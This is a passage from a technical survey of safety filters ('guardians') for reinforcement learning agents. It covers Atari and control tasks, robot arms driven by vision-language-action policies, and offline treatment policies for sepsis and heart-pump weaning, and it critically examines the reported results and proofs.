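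Penalties for corrections can also do harm. On the pendulum, the heaviest weight lowered TD3's return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the obstacle task, moving from no penalty to the heaviest one increased the guardian's corrections of A2C from about 57 per test run to 100 in every run, and lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1. On the pendulum, however, a moderate penalty helped A2C, raising its return from −177 without a penalty to −24.6 and reducing corrections from 170 to 0.5. A penalty changes the task that the actor is learning, and it seems that designers can only find a good weight by trying several.

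### Keeping forbidden actions out of the value estimates

In RLPD-GX, the method from their 2025 paper *Guardian*, Cai and colleagues store the executed action rather than the proposed one. The guardian also limits the value estimates to permitted actions. Suppose the next state has one permitted action worth 10 and one forbidden action that the critic wrongly scores at 50. If the actor is equally likely to choose either, an ordinary update values the next state at 30. The machine never carries out the forbidden action, so experience never corrects the 50. With the guardian's limit, the next state is valued at 10.

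To test the effect of guarded value updates, Cai and colleagues trained an otherwise similar learner on three Atari games, with the same guardian for its actions but ordinary value updates. Its scores rose and then collapsed, while the errors in its value estimates grew out of control. It went about as long without a safety violation as the full system did, so the failure did not show in its safety record. The effect was milder in a separate test on six games, where removing the guarded updates lowered scores, for example from 17,464 to 13,478 in Qbert.

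The collapse suggests that an algorithm can credit either the proposed or the executed action, as long as it does so consistently. Whichever kind it records, it should evaluate the same kind at the next step. When the guardian is part of the policy, Markgraf and colleagues likewise correct the next action before scoring it.

Cai and colleagues also prove that guarded updates converge. Each round multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ at 0.99, at most 37% of the original error remains after 100 rounds. The proof covers exact calculations over a finite set of states, whereas the Atari system uses neural networks. They also take the yes-or-no safety rule as given and assume it always permits at least one action. They don't specify what the rule forbids in each game, so it is hard to judge how much knowledge of the games it contains.

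*Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports an average score of 3.02 across 26 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The best competing method scored 2.69. About a quarter of the 3.02 comes from Breakout, where the system scored 20 times the human level, and the median scores were much closer, at 1.25 and 1.23. Removing the guardian lowered the score in all six games where Cai and colleagues tried it, so the guardian evidently helped the system play well. But the score measures points rather than harm, and a guardian can raise it by blocking poor moves without preventing anything that a person would call unsafe.

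A more direct test of safety measured how long the system could play Seaquest before its first violation. The median was 9,634 steps, more than double the 4,156 for the best alternative, a guardian based on a trained classifier. But a guardian that allows only permitted actions should prevent every violation, so either the guardian was switched off for this test or the test counted violations that the guardian's rule does not cover.

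### Does the actor come to depend on the guardian?

Corrections often become rarer as training continues. In experiments by Dalal and colleagues, a spaceship gradually learned the safety layer's evasive moves and needed fewer corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes the same trend in a car learning to drift. At first, the guardian heavily changed the actor's steering plans, and the car still strayed so far from its path that attempts ended early. Later, the actor proposed smoother curves that needed little correction.

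The actor doesn't always learn to avoid corrections, and aliasing explains why. If proposals of 1.0 and 0.4 earn the same reward, the reward doesn't discourage the actor from proposing 1.0. When Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 on the drone task with the guardian in the environment and no penalty, the guardian still made about 194 corrections per test run after training. The heaviest penalty cut this to 46 and improved the return. In the heating task, penalties could eliminate corrections, but the return got worse. On the pendulum, the actor needed almost no corrections even without a penalty.

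A low number of corrections is also weak evidence that the actor could operate safely without the guardian. A single correction may be all that prevents a crash, and the guardian keeps the machine in familiar situations, where the actor's proposals are more likely to be good. The actor may also return to risky actions through catastrophic forgetting, as the Pong actor did. The only direct test is to remove the guardian in a setting where failure does no harm.

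The actor's dependence on its guardian matters less if the guardian will stay in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that, in that case, the actor should train with the guardian from the start, because adding one later changes how the machine responds to the actor's commands. In its experiments, training with the guardian eliminated violations during training, sped up learning and made the pair perform better once trained. It also reduced *chattering*, in which commands jump rapidly back and forth.

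*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) goes further and proves that if the guardian keeps the machine within the safe set, an actor that pursues only its task can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. A guardian therefore need not limit the actor's performance, but the theorem applies only to the actor and guardian together. An actor trained this way may never stop proposing dangerous actions, and if the guardian fails, the machine will carry them out.

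## Can a guardian protect robots that act from camera images?

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model learns mostly by imitating demonstrations, and users often leave its weights frozen afterwards. A guardian can't change a frozen policy, so it has to make the robot safer by overriding risky actions.

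*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how often one of these policies, π0.5, behaves safely on a standard set of simulated tasks. The policy completed the task in 88% of attempts, but only 70.5% of attempts were free of violations such as pushing the wrong object, pressing too hard or tilting something it was carrying.

Guarding a robot that acts from camera images is harder than guarding the car in the earlier examples, because the images don't include a variable that measures danger. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) shows that the problem is easier with such a variable. Its guardian also protects a frozen policy, but it learns danger from the distance to the nearest obstacle. On a simulated arm reaching past an obstacle, it cut collisions from 70% of attempts to none in 100. A guardian can't use this method to predict that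 a bag of sweets is about to spill, because there is no equivalent distance to measure.

These policies also output several movements at a time, called a *chunk*. In Bolla's tests, π0.5 planned ten movements, covering half a second, and carried out five before planning again. A chunk that starts safely can still end in a collision, so the guardian has to check the whole chunk before the robot starts to move.

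### Imagining a spill before it happens

One solution is to predict what a proposed movement will lead to and then score the prediction. The prediction comes from a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings of a robot's actions and the camera images that followed. Many world models compress the current images into a long list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and use z and the action to predict the next latent state z′ rather than whole pictures.

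Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a guardian of this kind, called a *latent safety filter*, for a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles:

1. They recorded 1,300 attempts. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag cleanly in 150 and spilled sweets in 150.
2. They trained a world model on the recordings.
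3. They marked the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier ℓ(z) to give those a negative score and the others a positive one.
4. They used reinforcement learning inside the world model to estimate a safety value V(z). The formula is the discounted margin described earlier, with ℓ(z) in place of a measured distance. This step also produced a fallback policy that chooses the actions with the highest V.
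5. On the real robot, the world model predicts z′ for each proposed action. If V(z′) is above 0.3, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

The fourth step provides the early warning. In a simulated task where the arm had to lift a block from between two others, the safety value turned negative at time step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at time step 28, when they had fallen. The filter reduced the share of attempts that toppled a block from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the rest. A safety critic like the one Srinivasan and colleagues used, trained in the same world model, reduced that share to 22% only with a threshold so strict that the arm left 70% of attempts unfinished.

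For the real robot, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without it. The samples are small, but they involve a real failure that would be hard to write down as a formula.

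### When the imagination is wrong

A latent safety filter protects only against outcomes that its world model can predict. The Skittles filter still worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model could not predict that they would move differently.

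Errors can also make a filter too cautious. For example, when the world model for a simulated vehicle was trained on recordings with no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

Several papers address these errors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives an example in which a standard filter predicts too good an outcome while a robot pours blocks, and intervenes too late. It proposes planning for disturbances to the predicted latent state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead compares predictions with what actually happens and makes the filter more cautious when the errors grow.

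Adding a safety rule usually requires training a new filter. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting the user supply an image of the outcome to prevent, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests rules written in ordinary language.

### WAtcher

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does not need a separate world model. Its actor is a *world-action model*, which predicts video as part of choosing its movements. WAtcher runs the same video network a second time to predict the outcome of the chosen chunk, and a small added network called *Safe-Guard* scores the predicted outcome.

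In simulation, each chunk contains 16 commands and lasts about a second. Before the robot moves, the video network holds those commands fixed and produces one rough image per camera of the scene at the end of the chunk. Safe-Guard takes in these images along with the current ones, the robot's position and the commands. It gives a risk score to each command and one to the chunk as a whole, because a slow slip may not show up in any single command. If the highest score is 0.40 or more, the robot keeps its grip unchanged and backs up towards the start of the last accepted chunk. The actor then proposes a new chunk from new camera images. The robot stops after three rejections in a row.

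The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that otherwise takes 92. Nearly all of that goes on predicting the images.

To train Safe-Guard, Shan and colleagues altered the movements in recordings of successful work, for example by lowering the gripper into the table or loosening its grip on the way. They carried out each altered chunk, mostly in simulation, and labelled it by what physically happened. This produced 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them hazardous.

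The main test used four simulated tasks, including hanging a mug and stacking blocks, with 100 trials each. Every guardian was tested on the same 400 starting conditions and rejected about the same share of chunks, just under 7%. The table counts trials with at least one hazard, grouped by the type of the first hazard. In a *loss of support*, an object slips, drops or falls over.

| Guardian | Contact | Loss of support | All hazardous trials |
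|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 | 108 |
| Geometric collision check | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Modified ContactGuard | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| Safe-Guard without predicted images | 22 | 43 | 65 |
| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 | 39 |

Hazardous trials fell from 27% to just under 10%, and task success rose from 78.5% to 81.8%. A version of Safe-Guard trained from scratch had 43 hazardous trials, the 10.8% reported in the paper's abstract.

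The geometric check used every object's exact shape and position, and it prevented more contacts than Safe-Guard did. But geometry doesn't show whether a grip will hold, so the check prevented few losses of support, which is where the predicted images helped most. *ContactGuard* (2026) also predicts the outcome of a chunk and cancels the chunk before contact, but it uses a separate world model. Shan and colleagues changed ContactGuard's design in several ways for this comparison, so the table doesn't show how well the original would have done.

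"Hazardous" is a broad term here, since the rules count even grazing contacts. Many of the 108 trials might have ended with nothing broken.

### The 39 hazardous trials that remained

Shan and colleagues replayed the remaining hazardous trials to find the cause of each hazard. In 22, Safe-Guard had accepted the harmful chunk. In another 12, a chunk accepted earlier had set up the hazard, for example by leaving an object where it would later fall over. Two hazards began during a retreat or a protective stop, and three remained ambiguous.

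The 12 delayed hazards result from the design of Safe-Guard, which checks only up to the end of the chunk. In principle, the safety value in the Skittles filter has no such limit.

Most of Safe-Guard's alarms were false. The actor proposed 9,936 chunks, of which 178 were hazardous. Safe-Guard rejected 146 of those and 520 harmless ones. That was only about 5% of the harmless chunks, but they outnumbered the hazardous ones by 55 to 1. In a smaller set of trials, each false alarm caused a retreat that lasted 1.4 seconds on average, which is tolerable for a robot stacking blocks. The actor was frozen, so it didn't learn from the rejections. It often proposed a similar chunk again after retreating, and the 178 hazardous proposals came from only 105 trials.

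Safe-Guard was less effective on unfamiliar tasks. On four tasks missing from its training data, hazardous trials fell from 119 to 69 out of 400. When Shan and colleagues left one type of hazard at a time out of training, Safe-Guard detected an average of 61% of the hazards of the missing type.

They also tested Safe-Guard on a real arm in 60 staged situations, such as a bottle standing in the robot's path. It reduced hazards from 43 to 6, and the arm completed the task 44 times instead of 18. A collision check using a depth camera left 19 hazards. In 60 similar situations without the hazard, Safe-Guard raised three false alarms. Before these tests, it had trained in simulation and on 258 examples from the real robot, each checked by a person. Training on the real examples alone left 23 hazards, and training in simulation alone left 25.

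General-purpose AI models did worse than Safe-Guard at spotting these hazards. On 300 test questions, Safe-Guard scored 94.2% for *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hazards it caught and the share of safe chunks it accepted. GPT-6-Astra scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%. GPT-6-Astra reached 81% when given the predicted images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and some examples. With these inputs, it scored 74.4% on unfamiliar tasks, close to Safe-Guard's 77.0%. However, the general-purpose models typically took 21 to 48 seconds per question with these inputs, which is far too long for a moving robot.

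Sharing a video network between the actor and the guardian saves time but makes the guardian less independent. If the network can't predict a certain hazard, the actor may propose an action that leads to it, and Safe-Guard may accept the action because it relies on the same network.

### Can the guardian pick a safer movement instead?

WAtcher retreats when it rejects an action. Since many of these policies are partly random, a guardian could instead sample several proposed actions and carry out the safest. Bolla tested this with 16 proposals at a time and found that learned monitors are poor at choosing among them.

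Bolla trained six safety critics and measured how often each one rated a random dangerous case above a random safe one, where guessing would score 0.5. Across all situations, the critics that could see the proposed action scored between 0.78 and 0.86, but a critic that saw only the situation also scored 0.86. The critics had mostly learned which situations are dangerous. When they had to rank 16 proposals made at the same moment, their scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.56.

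A shortage of useful examples may be part of the reason, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe proposals. Safe-Guard does use the action, since its balanced accuracy fell by 37 points when Shan and colleagues swapped in an action chunk from another situation. But that swap is a much cruder change than the difference between two proposals from the same policy.

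Choosing actions with an exact copy of the simulator raised the share of π0.5's attempts without a violation from 70.5% to 94%, though task success fell from 88% to 83%. The predictions had to be very accurate, since an error of about 3 millimetres in the positions of objects removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. The method was also far too slow. It took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first proposal looked unsafe, but the robot needs a decision every quarter of a second.

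Having a fallback mattered more than choosing among proposals. On one set of tasks, in 43% of the cases where the first proposal was unsafe, there was no safe alternative among 64 proposals. Bolla got most of the gain by checking only the first proposal and, if it was unsafe, trying two short lifting movements. This supports WAtcher's simple retreat, although Bolla still used the exact simulator for its checks.

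### TAIL-Safe

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) use a guardian that corrects the proposed action instead of replacing it. The guardian learns from failures in a copy of the robot's surroundings, which they build from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes.

They ran the frozen policy about 500 times per task in this copy, moving objects by up to 5 centimetres, turning them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed. At each step, the system combined three measures into a score h: whether the camera could see the object, whether the scene resembled the training images, and whether the gripper was well placed to grasp. A small network learned how to weight them, since the gripper has to block the camera's view when it grasps the object.

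The guardian's safety value Q then works backwards from the end of each run, which counts as +1 for success and −1 for failure:

Q(now) = min{ h(now), γ × Q(next step) }

Multiplying a negative number by γ brings it closer to zero but never makes it positive, so every step of a failed run gets a negative target, even the steps before the mistake. Q therefore predicts whether this policy will go on to succeed, whereas the value in the Skittles filter indicates whether any action could still prevent a failure.

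If Q is negative, the guardian changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest. It stops when Q is no longer negative or after ten steps. This works only if Q has a clear slope. When Ahmed and Begum trained an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier for comparison, its output was almost flat for 97% of unsafe cases. They therefore trained Q to peak at actions from successful runs and decrease in every direction away from them.

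On a real robot arm, the policy alone picked up a particular sweet in a reported 25% of 50 attempts and moved an object to a bowl in 20% of 50, with the objects displaced as in training. The 25% can't be exact, since a quarter of 50 is not a whole number. With the guardian, the policy succeeded every time at both tasks, though 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

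The test measured whether the robot finished its task, not whether it avoided harm, so a harmless missed grasp counts as a failure and a robot that knocks something over on the way to the bowl can still succeed. It is unclear how much warning the guardian gives, because Ahmed and Begum report 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 in another. Twenty-three milliseconds is less than the time between two of the robot's decisions. Q becomes unreliable once objects move further than they did in training. The copy reproduces how things look but not how they behave when touched, and it predicted success for some grasps that failed in reality.

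### Failure data, simulators and computing time

The designers of these three guardians got their examples of failure in different ways.

| Guardian | Failure data | Simulator | Speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter, Nakamura and colleagues | 150 real attempts with deliberate spills, labelled by hand | None for the Skittles task; the filter trains inside the world model | 15 checks per second |
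| TAIL-Safe, Ahmed and Begum | About 200 failed runs per task, all simulated | A visual copy of the actual scene | 2.8 ms per check, with camera measurements updated 10 times per second |
| WAtcher, Shan and colleagues | 7,392 hazardous examples, nearly all simulated | Two physics simulators | 32 ms per chunk |

TAIL-Safe takes the least time to prepare, about three hours including the copy of the scene, but it protects only one task in one place. Generating WAtcher's simulated examples took about 62 hours on eight graphics processors, and training its actor took about three more days, also on eight. But its guardian covers many tasks, and adding another to the data collection takes about an hour of work. The latent safety filter needs no physics simulator, so it suits soft bags and liquids, which are hard to simulate, but someone has to cause real spills to collect its training data.

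All of these speeds depend on hardware that a mobile robot may not be able to carry. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), the filter for a walking robot ran on an external graphics processor, which sent commands to the robot's own controller.

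## How does a guardian work when the actor may not experiment on patients?

Researchers can't let a program try out doses on patients, so to teach it to recommend treatment, they train it on the records of past patients. This is called *offline reinforcement learning*.

Much of the work concerns *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and uses MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 intensive care admissions. The state is usually a summary of the patient's measurements over four hours. The action is the amount of intravenous fluid and *vasopressors* (drugs that raise blood pressure) the patient receives in that time. The reward may depend on survival or on how well the patient's organs are working.

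*Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* (2023) notes that most treatment studies had used algorithms known to perform poorly without new experience. These algorithms tend to overestimate how well rarely used treatments work. Suppose 80% of patients in a certain state survive on the usual treatment. The records also contain ten rarer treatments with a true survival rate of 70%, each given to only three patients in that state. For each rare treatment, there is a 34% chance that all three patients survived, so the chance that at least one of the ten shows 100% survival is 98.5%. When that happens, an algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest average survival will choose one that is worse than the usual one.

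An offline program gets no new experience to correct the mistake. The mistake also spreads to earlier states, because the program calculates each state's value from the best value that seems reachable from it. A common remedy, *conservative Q-learning*, lowers the estimated value of treatments that are missing from the records.

### Medical dead-ends

Medical records may contain too little data to reveal the best treatment but enough deaths to show which treatments to avoid. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) looked for *dead-ends*, states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. A drone flying too fast to avoid an obstacle is in a similar state, but there are no equations of motion for predicting what will happen to a patient.

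Under their rule for avoiding dead-ends, if a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with probability at least λ, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if a treatment leads to either outcome 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

To apply the rule, they train a network with a reward of −1 when a patient dies, 0 otherwise, and no discounting. Its value Q_D(s, a) is then minus the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a. The rule becomes:

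π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a dose leaves a 30% risk of death even with the best possible care afterwards, Q_D is −0.3 and the policy may choose that dose at most 70% of the time. Q_D is a safety critic that assumes the best possible care after the dose, whereas the critic that Srinivasan and colleagues trained assumes that the current actor continues under its guardian.

The rule is weak when the patient has good options, since it lets the policy choose the dose with a 30% risk up to 70% of the time, even if another dose carries a risk of only 5%. In a dead-end, the rule is impossible to follow because it limits the probability of choosing each treatment to zero, yet the policy has to choose one.

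Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They grouped doctors' choices into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Because deaths were rare, each training batch of 64 examples included two from the final hours of patients who died. A second network learned to estimate the chance of recovery, as a check on the first.

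In theory, Q_D is exactly −1 in a dead-end. In practice, the system raised a red flag when the median estimated risk of death across the 25 treatments was above 25% and the median estimated chance of recovery was below 75%. A red flag means high risk, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading it as a true dead-end. The networks also overestimate values, as is usual, which makes treatments look safer than they are, so the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangers.

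In the test group, 32.6% of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. With 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors, flags this long amount to about 92 correct warnings and 13 false ones. Roughly two-thirds of the patients who died had no such warning.

It is harder to tell whether the treatments caused any of the deaths. In 151 patients with long enough records around their first flag, the estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatments doctors gave also scored well below the best five of the 25 options. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that treatment choices may have helped push patients into dead-ends. But doctors also increase doses because a patient is getting worse, and the records don't show what would have happened under different treatment. Fatemi and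 colleagues leave this causal question to later work, and they had not yet tested the system at another hospital or asked doctors to review its advice.

The failure signal is imperfect too. The last record of a patient who died counts as the death, even if that record dates from hours or days earlier, when the patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. The networks therefore receive the same label whether the patient was untreatable or someone decided to stop treatment.

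The system is a monitor that warns doctors but cannot override them, and it has no fallback policy. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) describes a later system that uses dead-ends to warn against drugs that can damage the kidneys.

### A guardian that detects unfamiliar treatment

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues use a guardian that learns which combinations of patient state and treatment appear in the records, rather than learning from deaths. Their method, OGSRL, keeps the policy close to those combinations.

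Yan and colleagues point out that a familiar treatment can still lead to an unfamiliar state, where value estimates are also unreliable. The guardian therefore accounts for states as well as treatments. Conservative Q-learning does not address the problem of unfamiliar states.

OGSRL works in three steps:

1. A classifier learns the smallest boundary that encloses nearly all the recorded pairs of state and treatment.
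2. A model learned from the same records predicts the patient's next state after each treatment.
3. An optimiser searches for the policy that earns the most reward in this model while keeping certain costs within limits.

The third step is a constrained Markov decision process with two kinds of limit:

E[ Σ γᵗgₜ ] ≤ c_g and E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ c̄

Here gₜ is 1 if the state and treatment at step t lie outside the boundary and 0 if they lie inside. The other cost, cₜ, covers physiological limits. Yan and colleagues require an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour.

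A large volume of fluid might lie inside the boundary for a patient who has received little so far, and outside it for one who has already had many litres. However, the boundary reflects only what is familiar, so it would include excess fluid if doctors routinely gave too much, and exclude a better treatment that nobody had tried. The physiological limits are meant to catch familiar treatments that do harm, but they cover only two measurements.

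The limit on unfamiliarity also applies to an average over many patients. With c_g at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, the chance of crossing the boundary within 20 four-hour steps is at most about 6%, if the model predicts patients correctly. Unlike a shield, the guardian acts only while the optimiser computes the policy, not at the bedside.

The method was tested on 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The state had 13 variables, chosen mainly for their correlation with the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. Blood pressure was not included, although vasopressors are given to raise it. The guardian therefore cannot detect whether a dose is unusual for a patient's blood pressure.

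### An error in the guarantee

Yan and colleagues support the guardian with a theorem about the chance that the learned boundary takes in unfamiliar territory. Let N be the number of recorded pairs, α the share of pairs that an ideal boundary would leave out, and α_c the slightly larger share that the learned boundary may leave out. According to Theorem 1 in their preprint, the chance of failure is at most:

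exp( −2N²(α_c − α) )

The proof in the appendix arrives at a different formula:

exp( −2N(α_c − α)² )

The proof uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, under which the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Here t is α_c − α, so the formula in the appendix is correct, and the one in the theorem has the square in the wrong place.

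For 95% confidence with a gap of 0.01 between α_c and α, the theorem requires 13 recorded pairs, while the corrected formula requires about 15,000. The database contains enough pairs, but Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent pairs, and successive records of one patient are not independent. The proof also relies on the learned region's volume being no larger than the ideal region's to show that it lies inside, but a smaller region can lie partly outside a larger one.

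These errors did not affect the experiments, in which Yan and colleagues used a different guardian because the theorem's classifier was too slow for large data sets. This guardian uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bump over every recorded pair and adds up the bumps to estimate how densely the records cover any point. The guardian treats points below a certain density as unfamiliar. Theorem 1 does not cover this guardian, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

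A further theorem guarantees that the policy will be safe and close to the best possible, within a margin of error. Part of that margin shrinks only as N × h²⁸ grows, where h is the width of the bumps. The exponent is the sum of 13 variables for the present state, 13 for the next state and two for the doses. If h is 0.5, N must be about 270 million for N × h²⁸ to reach 1. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use with a few hundred thousand records.

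### Estimating results without treating anyone

Since nobody can try the new policy on patients, its designers use off-policy evaluation. One method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new policy favours.

Suppose doctors gave 100 similar patients one dose each. They gave 20 a high dose, and 18 survived. They gave the other 80 a low dose, and 56 survived. The new policy would give the high dose to 60% of patients instead of 20%, and the low dose to 40% instead of 80%.

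| Dose | Patients | Survivors | Weight | Weighted survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 18 | 60% / 20% = 3 | 54 |
| Low | 80 | 56 | 40% / 80% = 0.5 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | | 82 |

The estimated rise in survival from 74% to 82% is correct only if the two groups were alike. If doctors reserved the high dose for stronger patients, and the records don't show who was stronger, part of the estimated improvement is due to the patients' strength rather than the dose.

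The method also becomes unreliable over long treatments, because the weights multiply. A patient who received the high dose at ten decisions in a row would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so a single survivor could determine the result. If doctors never gave a treatment that the new policy recommends, there are no patients to weight.

The main alternative is to simulate patients with a model learned from the records, which is how Yan and colleagues estimated mortality. They started with real patients from the test group and let the policy choose a treatment. The model then predicted the next state from similar past cases, and the process repeated. Their mortality estimate was the share of simulated patients who reached a "dead" state before the simulation ended.

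Estimated mortality was 6.32% under doctors' decisions and 1.38% under OGSRL, which gives the reported 78% reduction. The published abstract correctly calls this a reduction in "mortality estimates". No patient received treatment under the OGSRL policy, so the figure doesn't directly measure survival.

The next table compares four learning methods with and without the guardian. Agreement is the share of recommendations close to what the doctor did.

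| Method | Estimated mortality, no guardian | Estimated mortality, guardian | Agreement, no guardian | Agreement, guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 4.86% | 5.53% | 79% | 91% |
| A variant of it | 4.81% | 5.17% | 83% | 83% |
| Model-based, no physiological limits | None | 2.32% | About 0% | 57% |
| Model-based, with limits (OGSRL) | None | 1.38% | About 0% | 55% |

The two model-based methods needed the guardian, because without it their simulated patients became so unstable that Yan and colleagues could not calculate mortality. The policy with physiological limits but no guardian changed the vasopressor dose between steps about 12 times as much as doctors did, while OGSRL's changes matched the doctors'. OGSRL also reduced the number of simulated states with low oxygen by 49.8% and with low urine output by 19.6%.

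But the guardian slightly raised estimated mortality for both versions of conservative Q-learning. The two methods with the lowest estimated mortality were trained in the same kind of model that was used to test them. A policy trained this way can learn to exploit the model's errors, and the test model may have the same errors.

The absence of blood pressure from the model's 13 variables could produce an error of this kind. Suppose the policy recommends little vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low. The model compares this patient with past patients who had similar values on the 13 variables and received little vasopressor. Many of them may have received little because their blood pressure was normal, and they survived. The model would then predict survival for a patient who needed the drug.

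The reported 51% rise in reward is also hard to interpret. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, so an improvement from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, while an improvement from 20 to 10 raises it by only 0.05. The policy therefore gets much more reward for helping patients who are nearly well than for helping the sickest.

### Weaning patients from heart pumps

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar guardian to a much smaller set of patients. They were in *cardiogenic shock*, in which the heart pumps too little blood to supply the organs, and each had a small pump to assist the heart. Doctors turn the pump down step by step as a patient recovers. The policy chose a pump level from 2 to 9.

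The data came from 379 patients, with an average of 65.5 hours of recordings each, and included few examples of unstable patients at low pump levels. A model is therefore least reliable in these cases, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

Their method, CORMPO, also uses kernel density estimation, but changes the reward instead of setting a limit:

new reward = r − λ( τ − log p(s, a) )

Here p is the density of the records around a state and pump level, τ is the threshold for familiarity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose τ is −5 and λ is 0.1. A combination with a log density of −8 lowers the reward by 0.3, and one with a log density of −3 raises it by 0.2. The policy therefore earns a bonus for choosing very familiar combinations. Because this guardian works through the reward, it discourages unfamiliar actions but does not forbid them.

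Many offline methods instead penalise actions whose results are hard to predict. Tumay and colleagues argue that this confuses two kinds of uncertainty. A result may be unpredictable because the records contain few similar cases, or because patients vary even when the records contain many. A density penalty applies only when data are scarce, so it doesn't discourage a well-documented treatment with variable results.

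They also adjusted the reward to discourage jumps of more than two pump levels and to encourage lowering the pump when the patient was stable. A *digital twin*, a neural network that predicts the patient's next measurements, then simulated 1,000 six-hour episodes for each policy. These are the results for policies trained on the real recordings:

| Policy | Physiological reward | Penalty for large jumps | Weaning score |
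|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of doctors | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| Best other offline method by reward | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

CORMPO had the highest physiological reward, which is based on blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength. It beat the best alternative by about 30% (0.687 ± 0.106 against 0.530 ± 0.152), but the results varied considerably between training runs. CORMPO also made almost no large jumps. Imitating doctors gave a much better weaning score but a very low reward.

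The abstract also reports an 82.6% improvement in clinical metrics. That figure is the reduction in the jump penalty on synthetic data from the digital twin. On the real recordings, the reduction was 73%.

Tumay and colleagues chose a digital twin partly because importance weights would be unreliable with so few records of some treatments, and because doctors can inspect a patient's predicted course. But the twin has no information about surgery or drugs the patient may be receiving at the same time. The researchers designed the clinical measures themselves, and intensive care doctors had not yet reviewed them. Abiomed, which makes heart pumps, partly funded the work and employs one of the researchers.

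### What a four-hour step can hide

The sepsis studies by Fatemi and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues both divide patient records into four-hour steps. Clinicians make treatment decisions at irregular times, sometimes minutes apart. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined how using regular steps affects the data and the policies learned from it.

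Suppose a patient's glucose rises at 10:00 and a nurse increases the insulin at 10:14. If the records are divided into four-hour steps, both events fall in the step from 8:00 to 12:00. The recommended practice is to pair each action with the measurements from the step before, so that a policy can't use information from after the action. But this pairs the increase in insulin with the glucose level from before 8:00, and the rise that prompted the increase looks like its result, so an algorithm could learn that insulin raises glucose.

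Frost and colleagues looked for this reversal in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients who received insulin. The reversal occurred in more than 70% of the cases in which staff adjusted the insulin after an abnormal reading, and longer steps made it more common. Averaging also hid dangerous readings. For example, a glucose level of 3 millimoles per litre is too low and one of 11 is too high, but their average of 7 is normal.

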